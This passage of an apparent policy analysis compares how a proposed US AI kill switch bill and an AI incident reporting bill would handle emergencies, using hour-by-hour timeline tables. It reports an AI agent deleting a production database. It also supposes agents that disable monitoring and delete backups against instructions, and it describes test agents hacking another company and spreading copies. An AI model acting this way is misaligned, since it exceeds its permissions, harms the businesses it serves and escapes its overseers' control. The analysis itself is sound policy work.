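| Day 18 | Officials lift the order, as in June | Order still in force | Model back online for eight days |
| Day 37 | | Court decides whether to grant a stay | |
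| Day 207 | | Court rules | |

The bill as written would give this company a stronger case in court than Anthropic had, but the case would not be decided any sooner. The company would probably do what Anthropic did and negotiate with the officials who can lift the order.

With the three safeguards, the published finding would show within a day that the secretary was relying on a test. The judges could compare that finding with the bill's exclusion for testing and rule without deciding how dangerous the jailbreak was. That would be a good result if the alarm was false, but if it was real, the court would put a dangerous model back online because Congress had written the wrong trigger, and officials would be tempted to use an export letter the same evening. The safeguards cannot fix a trigger that misses the danger. If Congress widened the trigger to include a credible risk, the judges would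 have to examine the evidence, including whether the rival models really did the same.

### A model acting outside its instructions, hour by hour

The bill suits the second case much better. Lieu describes an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April and, when asked why, replied that it should have asked first. Suppose something similar happens on a larger scale. A provider's model runs agents for several hundred businesses, including power companies. After an update, some of the agents start switching off monitoring tools and deleting backups, against their instructions. The provider wants to keep the service running while it looks for the cause. A power company calls CISA, and the secretary signs an order six hours later.

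| Time since the order | June letter | Bill as written | Bill with three safeguards (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Provider needs a licence to serve foreigners | Provider must suspend the agents | Provider must suspend the agents |
| Hour 3 | Agents keep running at US businesses if the provider can sort its users | Agents stop, and provider saves its records | Agents stop, and provider saves its records |
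| Hour 24 | Nothing due | Nothing due | Department publishes its finding |
| Hour 48 | Nothing due | Last chance to ask for reconsideration, with the cause still unknown | Last chance to ask for reconsideration, with the cause still unknown |
| Day 5 | Provider finds the faulty update | Provider finds the faulty update | Provider finds the faulty update and tells the court |
| Day 10 | Nothing due | Nothing due | Court lifts or narrows the order if the repair works |
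| Day 14 | Nothing due | Nothing due | Order ends unless the court has extended it |
| Day 15 | Nothing due | Provider's incident report due by about now | Provider's incident report due by about now |

Export law is almost useless here, because the danger has nothing to do with foreigners. It would stop the agents in American power companies only if the provider could not tell foreign customers from American ones and so cut off both. The agents' behaviour clearly meets the bill's definition of a loss of control, and the secretary could suspend them without cutting off ordinary chatbot users. The provider would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, which engineers need to find the cause.

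However, the government might hear about such an incident too late. The provider would have 15 days to report it, and officials in this example find out sooner only because a customer calls them.

The order is also much harder to end than to start. The provider has a repair on day 5, but the 48 hours for asking the secretary to reconsider ran out on day 2, and the bill has no procedure for lifting an order when the facts change. A sensible secretary would lift it anyway, but one who disliked the company or feared blame for a second incident could leave it in force. The illustrative version requires a decision by day 10, and the judges could extend the order if the repair had failed.

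Under the extra rules, some of the people handling the emergency would also have to prepare a file for the court. In this case, most of it would come from the records that the provider must save anyway. Fourteen days would sometimes be too short. Anthropic needed most of the 18 days in June for its new filter, so officials would have had to ask for one extension and explain to a judge why the whole model had to stay offline in the meantime.

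### The AI Incident Reporting Act

A separate bill would do more to warn officials in time. Moran introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) on 25 June, a month before he co-sponsored the kill switch bill. Developers would have to report certain incidents and capabilities to the Commerce Department within seven days, or sooner if there was an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm. The department would set the thresholds that determine which models are covered. A model could be covered even if its developer had not released it or earned anything from it.

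The Act would probably have applied to both of the events that Lieu and Moran cite. Developers would have to report capabilities that could materially help with serious cyberattacks, whether or not anyone had used them, so Fable's abilities would probably have qualified. The exclusion for testing covers only behaviour that a developer brings out solely through an evaluation designed to produce it, and only if the model is not in production use and the behaviour does not suggest that the model would act similarly once deployed. OpenAI designed its test to make agents hack, but not to make them hack another company, so the exclusion probably would not have covered that incident. Developers would also have to report near misses that only luck or a third party prevented from becoming serious.

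The shorter deadline could have mattered in July. If OpenAI's staff had recognised the security alarm of 27 June as a reportable event, their report would have been due by 4 July, four days before the agents reached the public internet. A 15-day deadline would have given them until 12 July, after the agents had broken into Hugging Face. But the staff let the tests continue, and neither deadline would help if staff did not recognise the event as reportable.

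The department would have to tell congressional leaders and six committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving a report of an imminent or continuing risk, and within 30 days of receiving a supplemental report. The bill sets no such deadline for a less urgent first report. The reports would be exempt from public disclosure. Officials could use them to respond to a national-security risk but generally not to regulate or punish the developer, which should make companies more willing to report. The bill does not create a power to suspend a model, so officials who received an alarming report would need another law to act on it.

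### Supporters, critics and prospects

The kill switch bill's supporters include the AI Policy Network, ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI. The sponsors cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters favoured requiring developers to be able to shut their systems down. As the sponsors describe it, the question was about the developers' ability, so the result is weak evidence that voters support letting the government order a shutdown.

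Bill Gates thinks the debate is premature. He told NBC that AI systems cannot yet seize computers on their own and keep people from shutting them down, and he would rather require monitoring (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). OpenAI's agents did take over another company's computers in July, although OpenAI could still stop them once it knew. OpenAI's slow detection supports Gates's preference for monitoring. But the company then took ten days to find every copy of the models, which suggests that shutting a system down also takes preparation.

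The government has its own reason to dislike the bill's name. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to push back on foreign talk of an American "kill switch" after the sudden restrictions on new models. A statute that required published reasons and set a court deadline would help those diplomats respond more than this bill does.

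At the start of December 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) shows that Moran's reporting bill is in the Energy and Commerce Committee and has no other sponsor. In September, the Senate blocked a related measure, Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to build in a way for people to shut their systems down.

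Bills that have not passed by early January expire, and their sponsors have to introduce them again. Lieu will be in a better position to do that, because Democrats will control the House and on 18 November elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post there. President Trump could still veto the bill if it passes. He said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority. Democrats will also have to choose between Lieu's approach and that of the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that concentrates on audits, transparency and incident reporting. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also stop states from adding new duties in those areas, and Lieu has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling.
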